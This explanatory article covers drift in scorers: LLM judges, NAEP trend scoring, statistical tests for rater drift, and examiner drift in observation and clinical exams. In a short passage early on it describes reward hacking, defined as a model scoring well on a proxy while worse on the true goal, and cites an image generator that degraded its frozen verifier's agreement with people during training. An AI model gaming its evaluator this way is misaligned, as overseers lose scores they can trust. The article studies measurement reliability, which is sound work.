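# Passive drift in automated scoring: how scoring old work again shows that a verifier has changed

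## What drift in a scorer is, and what scoring old work again can show

Automated scoring uses a program to grade work that a person would otherwise read, such as school essays or a chatbot's answers. For a long time the program was a set of rules or a small trained classifier. Now it is often a large language model, which receives the work with written instructions and returns a grade. For example, a team might grade its customer-service chatbot this way on a scale from 0 to 100, and find that the average grade fell from 70 in March to 66 in April even though nobody had changed the chatbot.

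The average score may have fallen because customers began to ask harder questions. Or the answers may be as good as before and the grader stricter, because the company that hosts the grading model replaced it or a colleague reworded the instructions. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) points out that a wrong guess can lead the team to roll back a healthy product, or to let a real regression through because it blames the grader. The team cannot tell which explanation is right from the average alone. But if it kept the March answers, it can have the April grader score them again. The text of those answers has not changed, so any change in their scores beyond chance comes from the grader.

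### Terms and neighbouring cases

A verifier is whatever assigns the score or verdict, whether a human examiner, a scoring program, a classifier or a language model. A judge is a language model used as a verifier. The material is the set of items being scored. Re-scoring means having the current verifier score stored items that were already scored at an earlier date, then comparing each item's two scores.

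*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge's result as the output of a model on an input combined with a context, which is usually the prompt. The verifier is then the model and the prompt together. A team therefore has a new verifier if it edits the prompt, even with the model pinned, or if the provider swaps the model.

Passive drift is a change in a verifier's judgments that nobody intended as a change of standard and that does not come from the scored party gaming the verifier. The literature has no single name for it. Educational measurement has long used the term "rater drift" for human markers, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) extends this tradition to language models that grade essays. Li writes "judge drift", and others write "version drift" or "evaluation drift". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu,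 2026) uses "evaluation drift" for human verifiers, who are visitors to the website Chatbot Arena. They compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. For pairs of models that never changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024.

An announced change of rubric differs from drift, at least in principle. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, took stored runs from τ²-bench, a test of AI agents in simulated customer service, and graded them again under four builds of the grading software. When the maintainers changed the grading of the banking tasks, they warned in the changelog that scores from before and after were not comparable. Even so, the change moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. An earlier release had altered the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline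 tasks, and its changelog listed the fixes without any such warning. The new criteria flipped the results of 77 out of 800 conversations in four older files, in both directions. The maintainers intended every one of those fixes, but for a reader of the leaderboard the change was drift, because that reader had no reason to suspect that the standard had moved.

Gaming comes from the model being scored, and it can happen while the verifier stays the same. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, uses the common definition of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a proxy while doing worse on the objective behind it. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), researchers trained an image generator against a frozen verifier, and the verifier's agreement with an outside panel fell within every round of training as the generator changed. Re-scoring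 old images would not have revealed this, because a frozen verifier gives an old image the same score as before. Re-scoring would also miss a second kind of "judge drift", easily confused with Li's. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use the term for a fixed judge that agrees less and less with people because the stream of cases has changed.

Scores also vary at random. A judge that picks its words partly by chance may give the same answer 70 on Monday and 72 on Tuesday, so only changes larger than this noise count as drift.

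### Splitting a change in two

Write Vₜ(x) for the score that verifier V gives at time t to item x, and let V₀(old) stand for the average score of the old batch under the old verifier. The team's dashboard shows V₁(new) − V₀(old), a comparison in which the verifier and the batch both differ. Re-scoring supplies the missing number, V₁(old), and with it the change splits:

V₁(new) − V₀(old) = [V₁(old) − V₀(old)] + [V₁(new) − V₁(old)]

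Only the verifier changes in the left bracket, so this is the verifier part of the change, and only the items change in the right bracket, so this is the material part.

Suppose the April judge gives the March answers 64. The verifier part is 64 − 70 = −6 and the material part is 66 − 64 = +2, and they add up to the −4 on the dashboard. The team was about to look for a fault in the chatbot, but its answers had become slightly better by the April judge's standard.

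Now suppose the March judge still runs, and the team has it score the April answers as well. It gives them 75.

| | March answers (old) | April answers (new) |
|---|---|---|
| March judge (old) | 70 | 75 |
| April judge (new) | 64 | 66 |

With this fourth number the team can make the split in the other order. The verifier part, measured on the April answers, is 66 − 75 = −9, and the material part, measured by the March judge, is 75 − 70 = +5. The sum is again −4, and both splits are correct. The change in the verifier lowered scores by 6 points on the old answers and by 9 on the April answers. Statisticians call this 3-point difference an interaction. The team can also write it as a separate term: −6 for the verifier on the old answers, +5 for the material under the old judge, and −3 for the interaction.

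*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses a simple model to help explain where an interaction comes from. In it, a judge assesses work on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, gives each criterion a weight, adds a constant offset and converts the total into a score with an increasing function. If only the offset changes and the conversion is linear, every item's score shifts by the same amount and the interaction is zero. If the weights change, the shift depends on each item's qualities. For example, a judge that has begun to mark down long answers will lower April's scores more than March's if the April answers are longer.

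The paper also warns that an average cannot show what kind of change has occurred, which is why it helps to compare scores item by item. If two answers originally scored 80 and 60 and the new judge gives them 60 and 80, the average is still 70, and a dashboard that tracks the average would show no change.

Naboulsi's study provides a real case alongside the invented one. A judge that could search the web classified 31,980 citations as real, fabricated or unverifiable. Partway through the run, the share of "fabricated" verdicts rose from 36.9% in an early stretch to 49.1% in the next, and it was 49.8% in the last. The mix of material hardly changed, as each design factor's share in every stretch was within 1.3 percentage points of its overall share. This points to a change in the judge, but the stretches contained different citations. Naboulsi therefore had the judge, as it stood at the end,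 classify 250 citations from the early stretch again. Counting up the published transitions, "fabricated" verdicts on those citations rose from 83 to 111, or from 33% to 44%. On 250 citations from the middle stretch, they rose only from 112 to 117. The samples balanced the prompt conditions and did not mirror the full run, so their percentages do not exactly match those for the full run. Still, the 11-point rise on identical citations accounts for most of the 13-point rise between the early and last stretches.

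The two parts can also cancel. On Chatbot Arena as a whole, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, which looks like a standstill. Over the same period the models had improved so much that Chen and colleagues would expect a typical one from the end to score about 78% against a typical one from the start. Better material and harsher voters roughly offset each other. (This is an estimate from unchanged models on fresh prompts, and nobody put the old answers before the voters again.)

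A team often has only three of the four numbers because the old verifier is no longer available. Sunkavalli compared twelve judges on school essays, and the provider closed access to one of them between the Portuguese and the English half of the study. Where old and new versions could both score the same essays, the largest change between versions was 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that tracked its pupils across that change would have seen scores fall by that much for pupils who wrote just as well as before.

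### What has to be on file

To re-score old work, a team needs the stored inputs, the original scores, a record of the verifier version and prompt that produced each score, and items that nobody has used to tune the verifier. Teams tend to discover that one of these is missing only when they try to re-score.

The stored input should be everything the verifier received, not just the answer. Naboulsi's second round reused the first round's prompt files, byte for byte, which rules out any difference in how the question reached the judge. Sunkavalli kept all 110,571 requests and responses verbatim. Storage does not help, however, if the new software misreads the old file. In Liu's study, τ²-bench's re-grading command did not recognise the mode in which four telecom files had been produced, rebuilt the test environment without some of its tools, and printed scores 59 to 82 points lower than the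 recorded ones. It gave warnings about individual steps but no error. The command reproduced the recorded score for a companion file that it did recognise. Liu calls re-grading a new measurement, so it needs its own check. Where the old build still runs, it should first reproduce the old scores.

Detecting drift by scoring old work again requires each item's original score, and preferably the verifier's raw reply. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran debates between pairs of judges and saw large shifts in the final verdicts. Their software had counted any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A, and it had kept neither the replies nor a record of which were readable. The researchers therefore do not attribute the shifts to the debates.

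The version record is most often missing. Naboulsi's judgment records had no timestamps, so the order of lines in the output file was the only evidence of when the judge had changed. A model's name is a poor substitute for a version record, because several of the names in Sunkavalli's study were aliases that a provider can point at a different model. Even a dated name may not be enough. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), an experiment using the August 2024 release of GPT-4o as evaluator found a strong effect in eight runs in May 2026 and an effect of exactly zero in eight runs in June, with the same protocol and model name. The paper attributes the change to a silent update by the provider. That is plausible, but eight exact zeros could also come from a fault elsewhere in the pipeline, and one case is weak evidence of how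 often providers do this.

A single version number is too coarse for graders made of several parts. Liu asks that each score be recorded with both the build of the grading code and the version of the task data, meaning the criteria and correct values that the code applies. This let Liu vary the two separately and find that all of the change in the banking scores came from the code. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes a similar record of the written policy in force when a judge scored an interaction, since the policy can change while the model stays the same.

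Items used to revise a judge's prompt are poor evidence of how the revision changed its scoring. If a colleague rewrites the prompt until the judge does well on fifty stored answers, the scores on those fifty will look good whatever happens to the scores on other answers. Li therefore keeps the items for re-scoring out of all calibration. The same records can easily end up being used for both, as in the system that Kleinkop and colleagues describe. It keeps a full history of inputs, evaluations and past prompts, which re-scoring needs, but also draws on that history to write the next prompt.

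### A changed verdict and a worse one

The −6 in the chatbot example is the difference between two sets of scores. It may mean that the April judge penalizes harmless phrasing, or that it catches errors the March judge missed. Re-scoring cannot show which, because neither set of scores is known to be correct. Finding out requires an outside reference, such as labels from people who checked the items without seeing the verdicts.

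Naboulsi had such labels, but even with them the second question was much harder to answer than the first. The judge matched the hand label on 86% of 71 citations from the early stretch and on 73% of 30 from the middle one. The confidence interval for this 12.6-point gap runs from −5 to +30, too wide to establish a decline, and all the labels come from one person. The questions about well-known works give a better hint. Most citations there do point to something real, yet the share of "real" verdicts fell from 66% to 55%. The judge almost certainly changed, and it probably became worse, though that is much less certain.

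A newer model is not necessarily a better judge either. Yang and colleagues tested four successive releases of the MiniMax model on three sets of paired answers for which human preferences were available. From one release to the next, accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points, and none of the nine comparisons was statistically significant. But many verdicts can change even when accuracy stays the same. If two judges each pick the right answer in 80 of 100 pairs and their errors never overlap, replacing one with the other changes 40 verdicts without changing accuracy.

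Human labels can also become outdated. Li's method assumes that the labels remain a valid standard, and Chen and colleagues give a reason to check this occasionally. In fourteen pairs of unchanged models that voters saw often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Labels that record which of two answers is better therefore seem to stay valid longer than labels that record whether an answer is good enough.

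## Exam answers scored again in a later year

School testing programmes dealt with drifting scorers long before language models were used for grading. To find out whether pupils write better answers than pupils did four years earlier, a programme has to ask some of the same questions again, and its scorers have to apply the same standard both times. Trend scoring checks whether they do. The programme keeps answers from the first administration, mixes them into the later scoring and has the new scorers mark them again. In the two-way split, the first marks give V₀(old) and the new marks give V₁(old).

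### Trend scoring in the National Assessment

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), run by the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), tests samples of pupils across the United States and follows their results over decades. In 2022 its 128 mathematics scorers marked about 2.1 million written answers to 282 questions. Each scorer sees one answer at a time on a screen, and the system can present answers that an earlier team scored. For example, in 2020 scorers of a reading test for nine-year-olds rescored answers from 2012, according to NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*.

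NCES's *NAEP Item Scoring Process* requires scorers to pass a check on old answers before they start scoring the current year's, and to keep passing it until scoring ends. The check measures agreement and the mean score.

To measure how often two scorers differ when no time has passed, NAEP has second scorers mark a random portion of each year's answers, about 1,000 per question in large assessments and 500 in smaller ones. This gives a noise floor, which is how much scores differ when the same verifier scores the same items twice under the same conditions. Scores from different years should agree about as often as two scores from the first year did. NCES allows the two agreement rates to differ by up to 8 percent on two- and three-point questions and 10 percent on questions with four to six points.

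For the mean, the scoring supervisor runs a paired t-test. The software subtracts each answer's first score from its new score, averages the differences and divides by the standard error:

t = D̄ / (s / √N)

Here D̄ is the mean difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and N is the number of answers. NCES's *t statistics*, a page of technical documentation from 2009, gives the acceptable range of t as −1.5 to 1.5. Scorers had to stop if t fell outside that range. The limit is strict, and NCES estimates that in large samples it flags about 15 percent of comparisons in which nothing is wrong. That rate seems acceptable if the only consequence is a pause and a discussion.

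After a stop in scoring, the trainer and supervisor agree on a plan and usually discuss some answers with the scorers or retrain them. If the problem persists, subject specialists help find out whether the training is at fault or particular scorers need more guidance, according to NCES's *Scoring Monitoring*.

A programme can also correct the results afterwards. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes the usual adjustment. If the new scorers give a representative sample of old answers 0.1 points less on average than the first scorers did, the programme adds 0.1 to the later results on that question. The adjustment is meant to make the two years comparable, regardless of which team scored more accurately.

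*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025), a report from the testing organisation ETS, mentions two more drastic options. The programme can treat the question as a different question in each year, so that it still counts towards each year's results but no longer helps to connect them. NCES may scale a question separately for each year in this way when the pattern of responses differs markedly between years. In the most extreme cases, the programme drops the question from the later assessment. A trend rests on a limited number of shared questions, so a false alarm that leads to either step does much more harm than one that leads only to a pause.

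### How the choice of old answers creates false drift

A simple random sample of old answers often contains too few of the rare scores. If 2% of pupils earned the top mark in the first year, a sample of 200 has about four top answers, too few to tell whether the new scorers recognise excellent work. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) points out that this shortage matters most when pupils improve and top answers become common. Trainers also need examples at every score to see where scorers are misapplying the rubric.

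Programmes often select old answers for rescoring based on the scores they first received. A balanced sample has the same number of answers at every score, while a proportional sample has the same distribution of scores as the first year. NAEP uses a mixture of the two.

Suppose that scorers give each answer to a question either 1 or 2. In the first year, half of the answers got each score, and a second scorer repeated the first score 80% of the time. Four years later nothing has changed, and the new scorers also repeat the old score 80% of the time. The programme gives them 100 old answers, 20 that had scored 1 and 80 that had scored 2.

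The first scores average 1.80. The new scorers raise 4 of the 20 scores of 1 to 2 and lower 16 of the 80 scores of 2 to 1, so the new average is 1.68. The paired t-statistic is −2.8, far outside NAEP's limits and also beyond the usual ±1.96. The programme would stop the scoring to retrain scorers who had done nothing wrong. If it adjusted the results instead, it would add 0.12 to the new pupils' average and report progress that the pupils had not made.

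The cause is regression to the mean. A first score is partly luck. Some answers with a 2 would have got a 1 from a different scorer, and some with a 1 would have got a 2. That luck does not repeat when the programme scores the answers again. In a sample of 50 ones and 50 twos, 10 answers would rise, 10 would fall, and the mean would stay at 1.50. But in a sample with 80 twos, most answers can only go down. With 80 ones and 20 twos, the mean would rise from 1.20 to 1.32, and the same scorers would appear lenient.

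More reliable scoring reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If scorers gave 95% of the answers the same score again, the mean in the sample with 80% twos would fall by 0.03. With 100 answers, that gives a t of −1.3, which just passes NAEP's check, but with 400 answers it gives −2.7, which fails.

The same problem can occur with automated scorers. If a team re-scored only the chatbot answers with the lowest March grades, the average grade of those answers would rise even if the judge had not changed, provided that its grades vary from run to run. A program that always gives the same input the same score would not produce this rise. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) note in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that their results also hold when either set of scores comes from a scoring engine. That may soon matter for NAEP itself, because the Institute of Education Sciences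 (IES) announced automated scoring for the 2026 reading assessment.

### The product-multinomial model

Donoghue and colleagues trace the false alarms to a wrong assumption about sampling. Cross-tabulate the old answers, with first scores in the rows and later scores in the columns. The usual tests assume that every answer is a random draw from all answers, so that chance determines both the row totals and the column totals. Statisticians call this a multinomial sample. But the programme has decided in advance how many answers to take at each first score, and this fixes the row totals. Each row is then a small experiment of its own, with its own multinomial distribution, and the probability of the whole table is the product of the rows' probabilities:

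P(table) = ∏ₘ Multinomial(nₘ; η(1|m), η(2|m), …)

In this product-multinomial model, nₘ is the number of re-scored answers whose first score was m, and η(k|m) is the probability that a later scorer gives such an answer the score k. γ(k|m) is the same probability for a second scorer from the first year. If the scoring has not drifted, η(k|m) = γ(k|m) for every k and m. The programme's choice of nₘ affects the overall means but not these conditional probabilities, so a sound test has to compare the conditional probabilities.

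Donoghue and Sgammato give an extreme example with three samples of 100 answers each. In all of them the later score is a coin toss that has nothing to do with the first score. The published table labels the columns as first scores and the rows as later scores, and these labels appear to be transposed. Its caption announces identical row probabilities and different sampling designs, which is only true if the rows hold the first scores. Read as printed, all three samples would have the same design and the later scorers really would differ. With the labels exchanged, the example looks like this:

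| First scores in the sample | Later scores | First mean | Later mean | t (first minus later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ones, 50 twos | 50 ones, 50 twos | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10 ones, 90 twos | 50 ones, 50 twos | 1.9 | 1.5 | 6.83 |
| 80 ones, 20 twos | 50 ones, 50 twos | 1.2 | 1.5 | −4.66 |

The later scorers behave the same way in every sample. But going by the t-test, they kept the old standard in the first, became much stricter in the second and much more lenient in the third.

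Real scorers do far better than a coin toss, and a mixed sample is less lopsided than the samples above, but it can still make unchanged scorers appear to have changed. McClellan and colleagues use a question on which 80% of pupils earn the single point, and second scorers in the same year confirm 90% of the points and 60% of the zeros. If a programme chooses 100 old answers in proportion to the original scores and another 100 split evenly between the two scores, 130 answers will have the point and 70 will not. Unchanged scorers would take away 13 points and award 28, giving a t statistic of 2.4.

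The choice of answers can also hide real drift. On the question with scores of 1 and 2, the later scorers might have become more lenient, raising 40% of the ones and lowering only 10% of the twos. Rescoring the whole first-year pool would then raise the mean from 1.50 to 1.65. In the sample of 20 ones and 80 twos, however, 8 answers would rise and 8 would fall, so the mean would stay at 1.80 and t would be zero.

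### Exact agreement and kappa

Agreement statistics depend on the choice of old answers too. Exact agreement is the share of answers that get the same score twice. It can be high by chance alone if nearly everyone gets the same score, so many programmes also use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (p_A − p_C) / (1 − p_C)

Here p_A is the observed agreement and p_C is the agreement that two unrelated sets of scores with the same totals would reach by chance. NCES looks into questions whose kappa is 0.7 or lower, or 0.6 or lower for questions with four to six points.

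McClellan and colleagues calculated what happens to their one-point question when the sample changes but the scorers do not. The odds ratios in the last column are derived from their tables.

| Share of sample that first earned the point | Exact agreement | Kappa | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in the first year | 84% | 0.50 | 13.5 |
| 90% | 87% | 0.41 | 13.5 |
| 70% | 81% | 0.525 | 13.5 |

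Agreement and kappa move in opposite directions, so a programme could conclude from the same table that its scorers had become more consistent or less. In the two-score examples that McClellan and colleagues computed, kappa usually fell, and it never rose by as much as 0.033. Selection by first score will therefore tend to make unchanged scorers look worse on kappa. Quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, also changes with the mix of scores in the sample. It generally rose when the researchers moved part of a sample from the middle of three scores to the lowest, and generally fell when they did the opposite.

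The odds ratio does not depend on the sample. It compares the odds that a later scorer awards the point to an answer that already had it with the odds for an answer that did not. But it measures association, not agreement, so it can stay the same when scorers become more lenient overall. On the question with scores of 1 and 2, scorers in the first year raised a fifth of the ones and lowered a fifth of the twos, which gives an odds ratio of 16. The ratio is still 16 if later scorers raise a third of the ones and lower only a ninth of the twos. It is also unclear how best to extend the odds ratio to questions with more than two possible scores, which include most written questions.

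### Testing within each first score

The programme could correct for this by reweighting the sample. In the example with no drift, each of the 20 ones would count 2.5 times and each of the 80 twos 0.625 times, which restores the first year's even split. The 4 rises and the 16 falls then both count as 10, and the false drop disappears. But Donoghue and colleagues warn that reweighting guarantees the right value only on average. The reweighted t may no longer follow the usual sampling distribution, so the programme cannot simply look it up in the standard tables.

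The better remedy is a conditional test, which uses the second scores from the first year. Among answers that first scored 1, the programme compares the scores a second scorer gave in the first year with the scores the new team gave. It does the same for answers that first scored 2, and so on. The first score only sorts answers into groups, so any luck in it affects both sides of each comparison equally.

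This produces one test for each score level. To get a single verdict, Donoghue and Sgammato use statistics that Donoghue and a colleague, Carol Eckerly, had proposed in 2024. The one that performed best is called E-weighted:

E_weighted = Σₖ wₖ(ȳₖ − x̄ₖ) / √(Σₖ wₖ² sₖ²)

For answers with first score k, x̄ₖ is the mean second score from the first year, ȳₖ is the mean re-score from the later year, and sₖ is the standard error of their difference. The weight wₖ is the share of first-year answers with first score k. Without drift, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With the signs as written here, a positive value means the later scorers are more lenient.

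Suppose the programme has second scores from the first year for 500 answers, 250 at each level. These second scores average 1.2 for answers first scored 1 and 1.8 for answers first scored 2. Unchanged scorers would give the same averages in the later year, so E-weighted would be zero. The lenient scorers give averages of 1.4 and 1.9. The weighted difference is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.061, so E-weighted is about 2.4.

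| Sample of 20 ones and 80 twos | Unchanged scorers | More lenient scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Ones raised | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Twos lowered | 16 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Paired t | −2.8 | 0 |
| Exact agreement (80% in the first year) | 80% | 84% |
| Kappa (0.60 in the first year) | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| E-weighted | 0 | 2.4 |

The paired test flags the wrong team. Exact agreement improves when the standard slips, and kappa falls by almost the same amount in both cases. Only the conditional test distinguishes the two cases. Its weighted difference of 0.15 is also the amount by which the mean of the whole first-year pool would rise, so it is the right figure for adjusting the later results.

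This method requires second scores from the first year. NAEP collects them anyway, but a programme that scored every answer only once that year cannot obtain them later, because any second score given now would come from the new team.

### How well the tests did in simulation

Donoghue and Sgammato compared the methods on simulated answers. Each answer had a quality drawn from a normal distribution, and a statistical model turned this quality into a probability for each score. The model's difficulty setting controlled how good an answer had to be to earn a given score, and its discrimination setting controlled how closely scores followed quality. To simulate drift, the researchers changed one or both settings for the second scoring without changing the answers' quality. They also varied the number of score levels, the type of model, the number of answers (from 50 to 1,000) and the way of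 choosing old answers. This made 78,750 conditions, and they ran each one 1,000 times.

In 3,150 of the conditions there was no drift, so any alarm was false. The paired t-test kept false alarms under control with proportional samples. The false-alarm rate was "grossly inflated" with balanced samples, and in between but still generally too high with mixed samples. The choice of sample alone accounted for 40% of the variation in the test's false-alarm rate. False alarms were rarer on questions where the first scores were evenly spread, because a balanced sample is also proportional in that case.

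The conditional tests did not have this problem. E-weighted gave false alarms in 2.1% of runs with balanced and mixed samples and in 2.2% with proportional ones. The researchers also tried two other ways of combining the tests, and versions of all three that use only the order of the scores. Average false-alarm rates for the six ranged from 1.2% to 2.2%. These are below the customary 5%, so the tests are stricter than necessary and probably miss some drift.

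Where there was drift, E-weighted detected it in 79% of runs on average, and the other five tests in 75% to 78%. Because these differences are small, the choice among the six tests matters much less than the decision to test within each first score. One of the other five adds up the squared results from each first-score level. In principle, it can detect when scorers have become stricter with good answers and more lenient with weak ones, changes that may cancel out in E-weighted. But it detected drift slightly less often overall, and it gave too many false alarms in a few conditions, nearly all with only 50 answers.

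The 79% depends heavily on how much drift the researchers put in. Their changes in difficulty were half or one standard deviation of answer quality. On a two-score question of middling difficulty and average discrimination, even the smaller change would cut the share of higher scores from 50% to about 36%, a drop that few programmes would need a refined test to notice. Detection was nearly perfect for the largest shifts, but it rose only slowly with the size of the shift when there were 50 answers, and it was poor when only the discrimination had changed. The simulation is strong evidence that the conditional tests avoid false alarms, but it is little help in deciding how many old answers a programme needs to catch a drift of two or three percentage points.

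### Three years of state tests

Drift of that smaller size may be more typical where trained people do the scoring. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises work by three of the company's researchers, Corey Palermo, Michael Bunch and Kirk Ridge. They analysed how a multi-state test was scored in three consecutive administrations from 2016 to 2018.

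The evidence came from benchmark answers that experts had scored, and the analysis modelled how far scorers' marks were above or below the experts'. This should reduce regression to the mean, since an expert's considered score depends less on luck than one scorer's first mark. Mathematics scoring stayed fairly stable. Scorers became slightly stricter on short answers in English. On essays, they became slightly stricter or moderately more lenient, depending on the writing trait they were judging.

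When the researchers applied these estimates to pupils' results, the cumulative effect was less than one scaled-score point, on tests whose scales span 432 to 582 points. That is negligible for almost any use of the scores, though it may be small partly because leniency on some traits offset strictness on others. The Center for Assessment explains that errors in scoring written answers have little influence on a total that comes mostly from multiple-choice questions, and that their influence grows as a test includes more writing.

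## Human examiners, and telling their drift from real change

A testing programme can keep written answers for years and give them to new scorers. A teacher's lesson or a medical student's examination of a patient happens once, and an examiner often scores it on the spot. If average scores later fall, the programme cannot rescore the earlier performances to find out whether the performances or the examiners changed. Recording the performances makes rescoring possible. It also lets the programme choose when examiners score each performance, which is useful even without rescoring.

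### Lessons scored over nearly two years

In *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2014) examined two years of scores for 458 middle school teachers. They wanted to separate changes in teaching quality from changes in the raters' severity. The scores came from the Classroom Assessment Scoring System–Secondary, a protocol for rating teaching and classroom interactions.

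Suppose raters score autumn lessons in autumn and spring lessons in spring, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average falls from 4.6 to 4.2. More data of the same kind would not explain the fall. Let L be the date of the lesson and S the date of scoring, and suppose the average score follows both dates in a straight line:

score = μ + αL + βS

Here α is the trend in teaching and β is the trend in the raters' standard. If raters always score a lesson a fixed number of days c after it takes place, then S = L + c, and the equation becomes:

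score = (μ + βc) + (α + β)L

The scores now show only the sum α + β. Ten times as many lessons would make the estimate of that sum more precise but would not help separate α from β.

To separate the parts, raters have to score lessons from the same date on different dates. The simplest way is to record all the lessons and score them in random order. With two rounds of scoring, the averages might look like this:

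| | Scored in the first round | Scored in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn lessons | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Spring lessons | 4.7 | 4.2 |

The original schedule would have produced only the 4.6 and the 4.2. All four averages together show that the raters became stricter by 0.5 points and that the teaching improved by 0.1. Each average comes from different lessons, but the autumn lessons were assigned to rounds at random, so the two groups should be about equally good. They will never be exactly equal, so this design needs more lessons than one in which raters score the same lessons twice.

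Scoring lessons in random order also helps a programme that doesn't estimate drift. If raters become stricter halfway through, they will lower the scores of both autumn and spring lessons. The drift still makes individual scores less reliable, but it no longer looks like a decline in teaching.

Real schedules are messier than a table with four cells, so Casabianca and colleagues used a statistical model. They extended a generalizability study, which divides the variation in scores among sources such as teachers, lessons and raters. In simplified form, their model adds three trends:

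score = teacher + lesson + rater + f(L) + g(S) + hᵣ(S) + error

The function f describes how average teaching quality changes with the lesson date. g describes how the severity of the raters as a group changes with the scoring date, and hᵣ describes how rater r departs from the group.

The trends in teaching were small. Rater drift was very large in the raters' first days of scoring, and some drift continued throughout the nearly two years. Casabianca and colleagues estimate that the differences between raters grew as they gained experience.

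Because raters drift a lot in their first days, comparing scores from those days with later re-scores will mostly measure how the raters settled in. A programme could avoid this by having new raters practise on lessons that do not count, or by scoring the first lessons again.

The lack of convergence is harder to deal with. Suppose one rater becomes 0.3 points stricter and another 0.3 points more lenient. The average stays the same, so a correction for the whole group would be zero, but a teacher's score now depends more on who watched the lesson.

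The trends were a modest source of variance compared with overall differences between raters, their errors on particular lessons, and residual error. But they can still distort a comparison of averages, because averaging cancels out most individual errors but not a shared drift. Suppose lesson scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and raters become 0.2 points stricter halfway through. The change accounts for about 1% of the variance in scores. If a researcher then compares the averages of 400 early and 400 late lessons, the standard error of the difference is only 0.07, so the 0.2 points would look like a clear decline in teaching.

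Raters can also drift in discrimination, meaning how well they tell better work from weaker work, as well as in severity. Park, in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, followed the raters of a teacher certification test and a high school writing test month by month. Both tests kept the same raters for long periods, so their scoring could be compared with their own earlier scoring. Park also simulated raters who changed in either severity or discrimination. Changes in severity had little effect on how accurately the statistical models classified the work, but changes in discrimination had more. This is plausible, because a model can estimate a rater's severity and adjust for it, but it cannot restore distinctions that the rater failed to make. A programme that compares raw scores with a fixed pass mark lacks this protection against changes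 in severity.

### The same recording, early and late

Examiners can also drift within a single day. In an objective structured clinical examination, medical students move through a series of stations and perform a task at each while an examiner watches, often with an actor as the patient. Each examiner sees many students in a row. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, describe earlier studies with contradictory results. McLaughlin and colleagues found that scores rose by 0.88% per station, or 8.8% over a ten-station exam. Hope and Cameron found that scores fell by 3.27% between the first and last groups of students.

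None of these studies could show that the examiners were responsible. Students who come late may do better because they have warmed up at other stations, or worse because they are tired, and the actor's performance may change as well. A recording rules out these explanations, because the student and the actor do the same things whether an examiner watches it second or fifteenth.

Yeates and colleagues used data from a third-year exam at Keele University with 113 students and 12 stations. Volunteer students were originally filmed at each station to compare groups of examiners who never saw the same candidates. Half the examiners watched the recordings on tablets between live students. Some saw recordings A and B early in their session and C and D late, while others saw C and D early and A and B late.

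Because of this exchange, differences in harshness between the groups of examiners, or in student ability between the recordings, have little effect on the comparison of early and late scores. A harsh group lowers the early average through two recordings and the late average through the other two. No examiner scores the same recording twice, so nobody can repeat an earlier score from memory. The balance was not perfect, because a technical failure delayed some recordings and taking part was voluntary. Of the 48 examiners, 38 supplied 157 of the 192 possible scores. The researchers therefore used a model that allowed for differences between examiners and between recordings.

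On a scale from 6 to 27, recordings scored 19.9 on average when they were among the first eight performances an examiner scored and 18.6 when they came later. The difference of 1.3 points is 0.35 standard deviations of the scores (Cohen's d). That is a small effect by the usual conventions, but 361 of 1,520 performances in the exam were close enough to a pass mark that 1.3 points could have changed the result.

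The order of the live students was another possible explanation. In earlier experiments, examiners had given a performance lower marks after good ones and higher marks after poor ones. These contrast effects, which resemble the influence of earlier context on a language model's verdicts, could have distorted the comparison if late recordings had followed better students. But recordings scored 19.5 after stronger students and 18.9 after weaker ones. This difference is not statistically significant, and a contrast effect would have produced the opposite pattern.

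Yeates and colleagues found no significant trend across all the exam's scores, most of which were for live students. Scores fell by 0.06 points with each further performance (p = 0.09), so the researchers call their drift result somewhat tentative. However, one moderate drift in the examiners' standard would fit both this result and the one from the recordings. The middle of the early half and the middle of the late half are about eight performances apart, so the overall trend amounts to a fall of about half a point between them. Based on the published test statistics, the 95% interval for that fall runs from slightly below zero to 1 point, and the interval for the recordings runs from 0.6 to 2 points. Differences between live students may have made the drift hard to see.

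The examiners knew when they were watching a recording, which may have made them more attentive or more severe. But this would explain the result only if it affected late recordings more than early ones, and it is hard to see why it would. A greater limitation is that the data come from a single exam. Earlier findings contradict each other, so examiners elsewhere may well become more lenient over the day, or not change at all.

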